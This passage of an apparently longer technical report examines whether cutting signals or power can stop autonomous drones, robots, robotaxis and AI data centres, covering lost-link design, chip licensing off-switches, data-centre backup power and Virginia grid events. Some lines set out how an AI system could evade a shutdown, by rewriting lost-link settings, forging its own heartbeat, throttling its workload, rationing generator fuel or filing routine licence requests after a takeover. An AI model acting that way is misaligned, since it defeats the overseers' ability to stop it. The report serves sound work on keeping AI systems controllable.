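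Ukrainian units still put up with long cables to keep a pilot in control. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian article from June, also found that pilots were still flying the drones by hand, with neural networks steering only the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible, but that armies would hardly want it.

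At least one Russian drone, the V2U, appears to work without a link to an operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian examiners of intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition and decision software. In combat, V2Us flew through jammed areas and selected targets independently. They coordinated in groups using visual markings, so there was no radio link within the group to jam.

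Bondar, who also wrote the March 2025 CSIS paper, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steers the V2U in flight, but much weaker evidence that the drone chooses targets well, and the casualties suggest that it doesn't. Because the drone has no command link, defenders cannot stop it by jamming one, and its operators cannot use one to call it back.

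The parts are hard to restrict because they are mostly commercial electronics with many civilian uses. Among 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, Bondar traced 57% of the processors to American companies. The components reached Russia despite sanctions.

Whether a person chooses the target depends partly on policy, which may change. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, but *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may be leading combat decisions as early as 2027.

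### Robots and vehicles that carry their own models

Civilian manufacturers put models on board because a robot that relies on a distant data centre reacts more slowly and fails when it loses its connection. Skydio developed its X10D drone after jamming defeated the drone's predecessor in Ukraine, but the X10D is mainly a product for businesses and public-safety agencies. It avoids obstacles using a three-dimensional map that it builds from six wide-angle cameras. Skydio told CSIS that its camera navigation originally worked only below 30 metres, because the ground showed too few distinct features from higher up. Better software raised the limit to 300 metres.

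Robots that handle objects can also work without a link. In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements of a robot's arms. It runs on the robot's own computer and needs no data network. DeepMind demonstrated it on two-armed robots that unzipped bags and folded clothes, and said that developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

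Working offline has drawbacks. DeepMind recommends a larger model to developers who need the best results and don't need the model to run locally. In its announcement, it also assigns checks on the meaning and content of instructions to an online service, and physical safety to controllers in the robot. A robot without a connection may therefore keep the controls that limit its movements but lose the service that screens people's instructions.

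The American company Figure published a more detailed design in February 2025. Its Helix system for humanoid robots runs two models on graphics chips inside the robot. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. The smaller one, with 80 million, adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Switching off the building's Wi-Fi would not interrupt either model, but it could keep the robot from receiving new instructions or software.

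Robotaxis fall between these robots and a remotely piloted drone. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, says that computers in the car do the driving, while remote staff advise it on unusual situations when it requests help but do not steer it. If the link fails, the car cannot get that advice or receive new bookings, but it can still steer and brake. Whether it continues or pulls over depends on how the company has programmed it to respond to a lost link.

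These descriptions come from the makers, who tested whether their machines work without a connection but not whether anyone could stop an uncooperative one.

### Physical force when jamming fails

Cutting the signal to a drone or robot with on-board guidance fails the fourth condition for a successful cut, that it removes something the system needs. The machine still needs an intact body and energy, so people can stop it by breaking it, trapping it, disabling its electronics or waiting for its battery to run out.

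Shooting down drones can cost far more than building them. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine first fired expensive missiles at cheap long-range drones, which it could not afford to keep doing. It then combined sensors that detect drones by sound and sight with mobile gun crews and small, cheap interceptor drones that destroy other drones in the air. This defence is more affordable, but it needs many people and machines in the right places every night.

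Interceptors must fly fast and high enough to catch their targets. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 uses its speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine relies on, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). As a result, Ukraine was shooting down little more than half of Russia's jet drones in September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Zoria also reports that Zelenskyy said Russia plans to spend heavily on more of them in 2027.

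The Strategist, a site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Ukraine has responded with faster interceptors that have AI guidance for the final approach. On-board guidance may also help defenders by letting an interceptor finish the chase alone while their own jammers are on. Friendly jamming can make a pilot lose control of an interceptor steered by radio.

Guns can defend a fixed place at the last moment. More than a dozen robotic gun turrets with computer vision stand near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, said the turrets put a cloud of fragments in the path of a drone on its final approach. By then the drone is close to its target, and the wreckage may still cause damage there.

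Nets are a simpler defense. Troops hang them over roads and positions to catch the propellers of small drones or set off their explosives early. They work however a drone is guided, but only where someone has put them up, and one explosion can open a hole for the next drone. A net or a locked door may be more useful against a civilian robot, which carries no explosives and may be too valuable to destroy.

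### Disabling the electronics with microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense bursts of radio energy. A jammer overpowers the signal in a receiver, but these bursts induce currents in the drone's wiring that can crash its computer or burn out its chips, even if the drone is not listening for a signal. One burst can disable every drone in the beam, which neither a gun nor an interceptor can do. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse also damages electronics through induced currents, but over a far larger area.

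In April 2025 the British Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers at a range in west Wales had brought down two swarms of drones in a single engagement with a radio-frequency weapon. The ministry said the weapon had brought down more than 100 drones across all its trials, had a range of up to 1 km and cost an estimated 10 pence a shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system at Camp Atterbury in Indiana and, by its own count, disabled all 61 drones, including 49 at once.

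The organisers chose the drones and the conditions in both cases, but a real attacker can prepare, for example by putting a closed metal layer around the electronics, which keeps out much of the energy. Suppose a weapon can disable an unshielded drone at 1 km, and a shield cuts the power reaching the circuits to a hundredth. The beam's power falls with the square of the distance, so the weapon has to be within 100 metres to disable the shielded drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers those last 100 metres in less than four seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the full kilometre.

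Shielding adds weight, and energy can still enter through gaps for cameras, antennas and motor wires, though a self-contained drone can do without some of the antennas. Restoring the weapon's 1 km range would take 100 times as much power, and the beam may also damage other people's electronics in its path. Microwaves are therefore a good candidate for defending a small, prepared site against many cheap drones, but a poor one for finding and stopping a machine somewhere in a city.

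### Waiting for the battery to run out

A machine that carries its own computer also has to power it. Figure's documents for its Figure 03 humanoid, which it introduced in October 2025, give the battery a capacity of 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a running time of about five hours at peak performance. The average power use is then

2.3 kWh / 5 h = 0.46 kW

or 460 watts. If people lock the robot in a building and cut off the electricity, it can work for about five hours. If it stands still and its computer and sensors draw 100 watts, it can stay on for 23 hours. The robot can also charge at 2 kilowatts through its feet by stepping onto a stand. With the stand still live, it could refill an empty battery in about 70 minutes, so cutting off its supply matters more than the size of its battery.

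Flying takes much more power per unit of weight. CSIS contrasts reconnaissance drones that stay up for one or two hours with the V-BAT, which stays up for eight to ten. These limits offer little protection against an attack drone, which may need only minutes to reach its target, but they are more useful against a machine that has to keep working for days to do serious harm.

A drone can also save energy by landing. Suppose a small drone has a 180-watt-hour battery and uses 600 watts in flight, so it can fly for 18 minutes. If it lands after six minutes and keeps enough energy for another six minutes in the air, it has 60 watt-hours left for waiting. With a camera and computer that draw 5 watts, it can watch a road for 12 hours and then take off without a command from anyone. Defenders can count on it landing within 18 minutes, but they would also have to find it on the ground.

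Recharging removes the limit as long as energy is available. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that could change its own battery in about three minutes. To make such a robot run out of power, people would have to take away the charged spare batteries as well as cut the power to the charger.

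## Can a machine be built so that losing the signal stops it?

Machines that keep running through jamming are designed to work without a signal. A designer can instead build a machine that stops when it loses the signal. The usual method is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine must receive to keep running. If the heartbeat travels by radio, anyone who jams it stops the machine.

Engineers call a machine's programmed response to silence its lost-link behaviour. There are four basic choices.

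| Response to silence | Example | What jamming does |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | An attack drone that has locked on to its target | Removes the operator's chance to call off the attack |
| Go home | A camera drone that flies back to its launch point | Ends the task but leaves the drone in the air |
| Hand over to a local fallback | A robotaxi that pulls over using its own sensors | Stops the machine only if the fallback works |
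| Stop | A radio-controlled crane | Stops the machine wherever it happens to be |

### Drones, cranes and chemical plants

Owners of civil drones can often choose what the drone does when it loses its control link. PX4, free flight software that many drone makers build on, can be set to make the drone hover, return to its launch point, land where it is or cut its motors. Returning is usually the most convenient, but it can fail if someone also jams the satellite navigation signals.

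A software fault can also make a fallback fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back by itself, but a software fault prevented it. It travelled about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

Industrial machines more often stop when they lose the signal. A crane operator's handheld radio sends messages continuously, even when the operator isn't pressing any buttons. If the crane receives no valid message for typically a second or two at most, it stops. A stop button that worked only by sending a "stop" message would fail whenever the radio did. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 therefore requires machines with wireless controls to stop automatically when they lose communication. The crane's brakes work on the same principle.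 Springs press them shut and an electromagnet has to hold them open, so if the power is cut, the brakes close and hold the load in place.

Safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt a whole process when they detect hazardous conditions, as Feldgoise and colleagues explain. Many also respond to the loss of a signal or of power. For example, compressed air may hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air supply fails. A common type of sensor sends a current of 4 milliamps for its lowest reading and 20 for its highest, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire. The plant can then shut down instead of treating the zero as a low reading.

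Losing the signal can stop a machine safely because engineers have worked out a safe state for each part in advance. Fuel valves should usually close and cooling-water valves should usually open. Some reactions produce so much heat that the pumps and stirrers must keep running, so these need backup power. Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried to reprogram its safety controllers. Some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut the process down, which exposed the attack.

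### How long should a machine wait?

Radio links drop for harmless reasons all the time, so a heartbeat needs a timeout, the length of silence that the machine tolerates before it stops. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles for 20 hours a day, and each stops after 10 seconds without a heartbeat. If gaps that long occur once per 100 vehicle-hours, the number of needless stops is

1,000 × 20 / 100 = 200 a day.

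A longer timeout reduces that number but lets a dangerous vehicle run for longer. The table assumes that one-minute gaps are a tenth as common as 10-second gaps, and that five-minute gaps are a tenth as common as one-minute gaps.

| Timeout | Needless stops a day | Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 | 140 metres |
| 1 minute | 20 | 830 metres |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 4.2 km |

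Suppose a needless stop costs $50 in lost fares and delays to other traffic. Lengthening the timeout from 10 seconds to a minute prevents 180 stops a day, which saves $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year. If one vehicle a year becomes dangerous and people have to cut its link, the longer timeout is worth having only if the vehicle does less than $3.3 million of harm on average in the extra 50 seconds. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. On these figures, a one-in-four chance of a death in those 50 seconds would cancel out the saving.

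A second link can reduce needless stops without lengthening the timeout. If each vehicle subscribes to two mobile networks, it has to stop only when it loses both. If each network has 20-second gaps at the rate above, and the gaps are independent, a vehicle somewhere in the fleet would lose both networks about once every 45 days. But one power failure can take down both networks at once, and hundreds of vehicles may then stop in the same few streets, a danger that the average of 200 stops a day does not capture.

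The heartbeat also lets strangers stop the machine. Someone with a cheap jammer could halt a delivery van and rob it. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous van moving could record heartbeats and replay them, so each heartbeat needs a signature and a number that the van accepts only once.

### When robotaxis stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

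Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at around 5 pm, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

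City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, and that a video showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind stopped robotaxis. A firefighter also had to leave other work to deal with a car encroaching on an emergency scene. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

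These cars stopped to wait for human confirmation, not because a heartbeat had lapsed, and Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake or during a fire. A strict heartbeat could have made the jam worse by stopping cars that could still drive.

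Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there can cross junctions with failed traffic lights without approval from remote staff. This should help fire engines get through, but fewer cars will stop if somebody deliberately cuts their link in a blackout.

Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, many of them in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation the next day, so the stoppage may have had nothing to do with a lost signal. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Wang (2026) found no reports of injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars.

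Running out of energy can have the same effect. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday.

A better response to losing the signal would be for the car to leave the road and park. But the car needs its driving system to find a space and steer into it, and in a loss of control that system may be what people are trying to stop. A simple separate controller could apply the brakes without the driving system, but would leave the car in its lane. A designer could combine the two by giving the driving system 30 seconds to park before the separate controller brakes, though a faulty car could then do harm for another 30 seconds.

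### A heartbeat for AI chips

Researchers have proposed a much slower heartbeat for the chips in data centres. Each chip would need a digitally signed licence to do a limited amount of work, and would stop when that allowance ran out. The regulator would sign the licence with a private key. The chip would hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out how this could work through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

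1. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own device number, a reasonable allowance and a genuine signature. The licence's serial number must also be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
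4. The meter counts down with each tick of the chip's clock. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in 6.8 days, so a licence for 14 days of continuous running would have to allow about 2 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

With 14-day licences, a regulator who refuses all renewals may wait up to 14 days for the last chip to stop, because some chips will have renewed just before the decision. If renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running after a week. A chip with one unused licence in its memory can run for up to 28 days. Petrie suggests storing several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but recognises that owners could stockpile them. The regulator could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

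Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but would have to be renewed more often. They would also use up the chip's secure memory faster, because it must record each licence permanently. Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would last just over three months with daily licences and nearly four years with 14-day ones.

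*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a stronger version for future chips, with thousands of small security circuits spread across each one. Every circuit generates a random number, and a licence works only if the regulator has signed that number, so an old licence is useless. Each circuit also performs a small but essential part of the chip's normal work and stops when its allowance reaches zero. A thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

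In this design the allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Cutting a building's electricity, even briefly, would leave its chips unable to compute until the regulator approved new licences. This could make a power cut much more useful, because restoring the supply would not restart the AI. But every accidental blackout would also leave legitimate users unable to compute until they got new licences.

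The main attraction of licensing is that it stops a chip without anyone having to find it or send it an order. A smuggled chip in an unknown building stops once its allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that an expired chip could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down, so a late renewal would do less harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies, and notes that licences could arrive on physical media if a chip has no internet connection.

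However, licensing is too slow for an attack that unfolds over hours, and it works only if somebody knows which licences to refuse. An AI agent that had taken over an owner's computers could keep submitting routine requests, and the regulator would approve them until somebody noticed the takeover. The meter counts clock cycles whatever the chip is doing, so refusing a licence also stops any harmless work on that chip.

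### What exists so far

Some of the necessary parts are already in use. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 describes checks that let only genuine firmware run and prevent owners from reinstalling old versions. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the most important security features a licensing system would need. In 2024 he estimated that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. The embedded security circuits are still a design on paper. In 2025 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave hardware-based controls in general its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning they lack even working prototypes.

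Companies and lawmakers have moved faster on locating chips than on stopping them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that NVIDIA now requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. The software helps locate a chip but does not make the chip depend on a licence.

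The same is true of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. Periodic inspections of the building where the chips are kept would meet this requirement. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, had earlier planned to go further, with rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they had the proper export licence.

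Negotiators are considering whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The act would not give regulators a way to switch chips off.

### Objections from chipmakers and security researchers

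NVIDIA opposes any built-in means of disabling its chips, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who got hold of the control could do harm far beyond AI. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that gave officials a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust.

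NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison fits a switch that someone can trigger remotely at any moment better than a licence with a known expiry date. A regulator could also require licences only for data-centre chips and leave medical scanners alone. But the regulator's private key would still be a single point of failure. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips.

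*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent bodies to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping backups in several places. These measures reduce the danger, but the design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so an owner can't replace it and neither can the regulator after a theft.

Security researchers doubt that a chip can protect itself from an owner who has it in a laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites one expert who said that the security community had broken the protection on every hardware security module it had obtained, even though these devices are built to guard cryptographic keys. The paper argues that putting controls on the AI chip itself makes the problem worse, because tighter security may delay or change the whole product. It considers separate verification hardware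 as an alternative.

Unlocking one chip is much easier than unlocking thousands, and Petrie's designs rely on this difference. The embedded version is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A government with access to chip factories would be harder to stop. An attack on a few dozen chips might also succeed, and that could be enough to run a model that already exists.

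Whoever issues the licences could abuse that power, for instance by refusing renewals to a business rival or to a country in a trade dispute. Petrie would keep the decision away from chipmakers because they have conflicts of interest, but a government may have its own reasons to refuse. Requiring signatures from several countries would make abuse harder, but if the signatures had to be unanimous, one country could keep everyone else's chips switched off by refusing to sign. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as another option.

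Chips already sold are another gap. Nobody can add security circuits to a finished chip, and a firmware update works only if the owner installs it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Neither condition would persuade smugglers to install it, because they have no warranty and don't buy from NVIDIA.

The industry's claims about feasibility deserve some caution. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The discussion also concerned only tracking,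 which is easier to build than a secure off-switch.

### Who decides whether silence stops the machine?

The maker first decides whether to include the heartbeat, and often has good reasons to leave it out. A robotaxi company wants its cars to keep moving during a mobile outage, and an army may want a drone to continue its attack after losing the link. A law could require the heartbeat, but officials could enforce it only against makers and owners they can reach.

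The owner may later be able to change what the machine does when it loses the signal. On a drone with open flight software, a few changes to the settings or code can make it carry on instead of returning home, and an AI system that controls the software could make the same changes. Putting the heartbeat check in a separate circuit that directly controls power to the motors makes this harder, because changing the main software would not remove the check. The people who send the heartbeat also have to keep the AI system away from whatever generates the signal, or the system could generate it for itself.

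Attackers who build their own machines can leave out the circuit that shuts the machine down when the signal is lost. They benefit from a machine that keeps running without a signal, and they can buy parts that don't need a heartbeat signal to work.

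## How quickly can cutting the power stop a data centre?

The AI chips in use today need no licence or heartbeat signal to keep running, but they all need electricity. How quickly a power cut stops them depends mainly on where the power is cut. A typical data centre that loses its grid connection can run for days on its own generators. Opening the circuit between the batteries and the chips stops the chips in less than a second.

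### From the power line to the chips

Electricity passes through several stages on its way into a large data centre:

1. A high-voltage line brings it to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
2. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings. The backup generators also connect here.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) passes the electricity on and keeps a bank of batteries charged.
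4. Cables and smaller breakers carry it to the racks of servers, where power supplies convert it to the low voltage that chips use.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) what happens when the grid voltage drops. An electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, which on the North American grid is less than a sixtieth of a second. The batteries take over, a signal starts the generators, and the computers carry on without losing a transaction.

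The batteries carry the load through a brief disturbance or until a generator has started, according to the January 2025 *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. They usually last a few minutes, and a diesel generator typically starts in well under a minute. Some sites use central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), while others put a unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A few replace the batteries with a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel that drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

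The table shows what each cut leaves running at a site with full backup.

| Place of the cut | Who can make it | What still powers the chips | How long they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line or substation | Utility or grid operator, often remotely | Batteries, then generators | Days, as long as there is fuel |
| Switchgear, with the generators stopped too | Site staff | Batteries | Minutes |
| Output of the central UPS | Site staff, or anyone at an emergency power-off button | Rack batteries, if there are any | Less than a second, or minutes with rack batteries |
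| A single rack | A technician | Energy stored in the rack's power supplies | Less than a second |

An emergency power-off is usually a guarded button near the exit of a computer room. It protects people from fire and electric shock, so it has to cut off the batteries as well as the incoming supply. Anyone in the building can press it, including a firefighter with no knowledge of AI. Some data centres don't have one because an accidental press would shut down the whole room. US electrical rules let owners leave it out if they wire the room differently.

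Without such a button, staff have to stop the backup supplies one by one, even at a site with 40 diesel generators. The control system may restart the generators unless someone switches it to manual. This process is slow but needs no special equipment.

Staff could also stop the cooling. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 50 litres of water. Warming that water by one degree takes about 210 kilojoules, which the rack gives off in less than two seconds. If the loop sheds no heat, the water warms by 30 degrees in under a minute. The chips then slow down and eventually switch themselves off. However, an AI system that reduced its own workload could keep some chips below their temperature limit, so stopping the cooling is less certain to work than cutting the power.

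### What a sudden stop does to the machines and the model

Most servers survive a sudden loss of power, although some disks and power supplies may fail when staff restart them. A server may lose data it was still writing. Computers that serve a model lose the answers in progress, but they can reload the weights from storage once the power returns.

A training run loses more, but developers already plan for interruptions by regularly saving checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which the run can resume. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by a firm that studies infrastructure risk, cites Meta's figures for training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Nearly all came from routine hardware and software faults, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training.

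Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A power cut then destroys 15 minutes of work on average. On 16,384 chips that is

16,384 × 0.25 h = 4,096 chip-hours,

or about $12,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Restarting a whole building takes longer than recovering from one faulty chip, so the true loss would be greater. Even so, cutting the power pauses a training run without undoing it.

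Large companies also practise losing power. Meta has cut the electricity to large production regions to test its batteries and its ability to move work elsewhere, according to Occam Edge. These drills are evidence that an owner can deliberately switch off a large site. But they also prepare the company's systems to keep a service running when a site loses power, whereas people who had lost control of an AI would be trying to stop it from running.

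### How long the fuel lasts

Large diesel generators burn about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A litre of diesel contains roughly 10 kWh of energy, so this rate implies an efficiency of about 37%, which is normal for engines of this size. A site that draws 100 MW therefore burns

100,000 kW × 24 h × 0.27 litres/kWh = 648,000 litres a day.

If the site's tanks hold two days' fuel, about 1.3 million litres, it depends on deliveries after that. A road tanker carries about 30,000 litres, so the site needs some 22 tankers a day, nearly one an hour.

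If officials cut the grid supply and stop the tankers, they could therefore expect the site to lose power after about two days at full load. But its operator, or an AI system that controls the machines, could switch off most of them to save fuel. The full tanks can generate 4.8 million kWh. At 5 MW, they would last up to 40 days, though somewhat less in practice because large diesel generators are inefficient at low load. Five megawatts could be enough to run many copies of a finished model.

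Cutting power to many sites at once would make refuelling much harder. The main cluster of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw up to about 4,250 MW. At the same rate of fuel use, it would need more than 900 tankers a day.

### What happened in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Several accidents there have separated many of them from the grid at once.

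On 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, disappeared from the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of sites at 60, which averages about 25 MW each.

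NERC found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them. Many used a scheme that counts voltage dips, typically switches the site to backup after three within a minute, and keeps it there until someone manually reconnects it. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

A similar event on 17 February 2025 moved about 1,500 MW more to backup, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. The largest transfer so far came on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, describes the sequence and gives preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. At 7:56 am a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a high-voltage line, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup. The loss of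 so much demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave it about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on its grid at the time. The data centres returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

These events involved only momentary failures of the grid supply, and nobody was trying to stop the computers. They still tested the equipment that would respond to a deliberate cut, at dozens of sites at once, and that equipment took over the load as designed.

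The substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 was a longer test, and the grid supply was actually lost. The BayNet quotes the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) as saying that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for "several days" in late June and early July. Mike Turner, a county supervisor, told Inside Climate News (*Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*, 2025) that the diesel generators had to run for four or five days. These accounts describe only the generators, so some servers may have failed, but operators would have had little reason to burn diesel for days if most of the servers had stopped.

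Runs of this length are rare. Inside Climate News cites a report by Virginia's legislative research agency, which found that most operators had had no more than two minor outages per site in two years. Nearly all lasted between one and five hours. Most sites have therefore never had to keep their engines running and refuelled for a week, and some would probably fail.

Data centres have plenty of generators. DEQ told reporters that it had issued permits for 5,447 of them in Loudoun County alone, with a combined capacity of more than 13.6 gigawatts (GW). That is over three times the maximum demand of the county's main cluster. Some of the permitted generators may not have been installed yet, and owners also buy spares.

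The Virginia events show that a grid control room cannot distinguish a data centre that has moved to its generators from one that has stopped, because neither draws power from the grid. DEQ may not be able to tell the difference either. After a winter storm in January 2026, it told Inside Climate News that it did not know how many diesel generators had run, because facilities do not have to report it (*Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*). Officials who cut the grid supply on purpose would need somebody at the site, or a way of detecting heat, exhaust or network traffic, to confirm that the computers were off.

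Cutting the power can also disturb other customers. In July 2026, when a first group of data centres left the grid, the voltage rose enough to push others off it. An abrupt order to disconnect several gigawatts could also knock out sites not covered by the order. The grid operator could reduce this risk by turning down power stations at the same time, but it would need some warning.

### Sites with their own power plants, and sites with no backup

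Some new AI data centres generate their own electricity because a grid connection can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, from July 2026, cites a count by Occam Edge of 12 US projects whose main power supply is on site, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 GW. A broader count by the research firm Cleanview found 59 data centres, totalling about 90 GW, that plan to build some generation of their own. Occam Edge notes that most of its 12 projects were not yet operating and that public records do not show how much of their generation was running.

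Permit records for Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis owned by SpaceX, showed 60 rented gas turbines on trailers with a total capacity of 1,445 MW.

A utility cannot disconnect a site that has no grid connection. If the site runs on gas turbines, officials would have to stop the turbines or close the valve on the gas pipeline. Turbines that produce 1 GW at 35% efficiency burn roughly 270,000 cubic metres of gas an hour. Gas is hard to store in such quantities, so closing the valve may be quite effective. Unless the site has a large store of liquefied gas or can burn another fuel, the turbines stop soon after the pressure in the pipeline falls.

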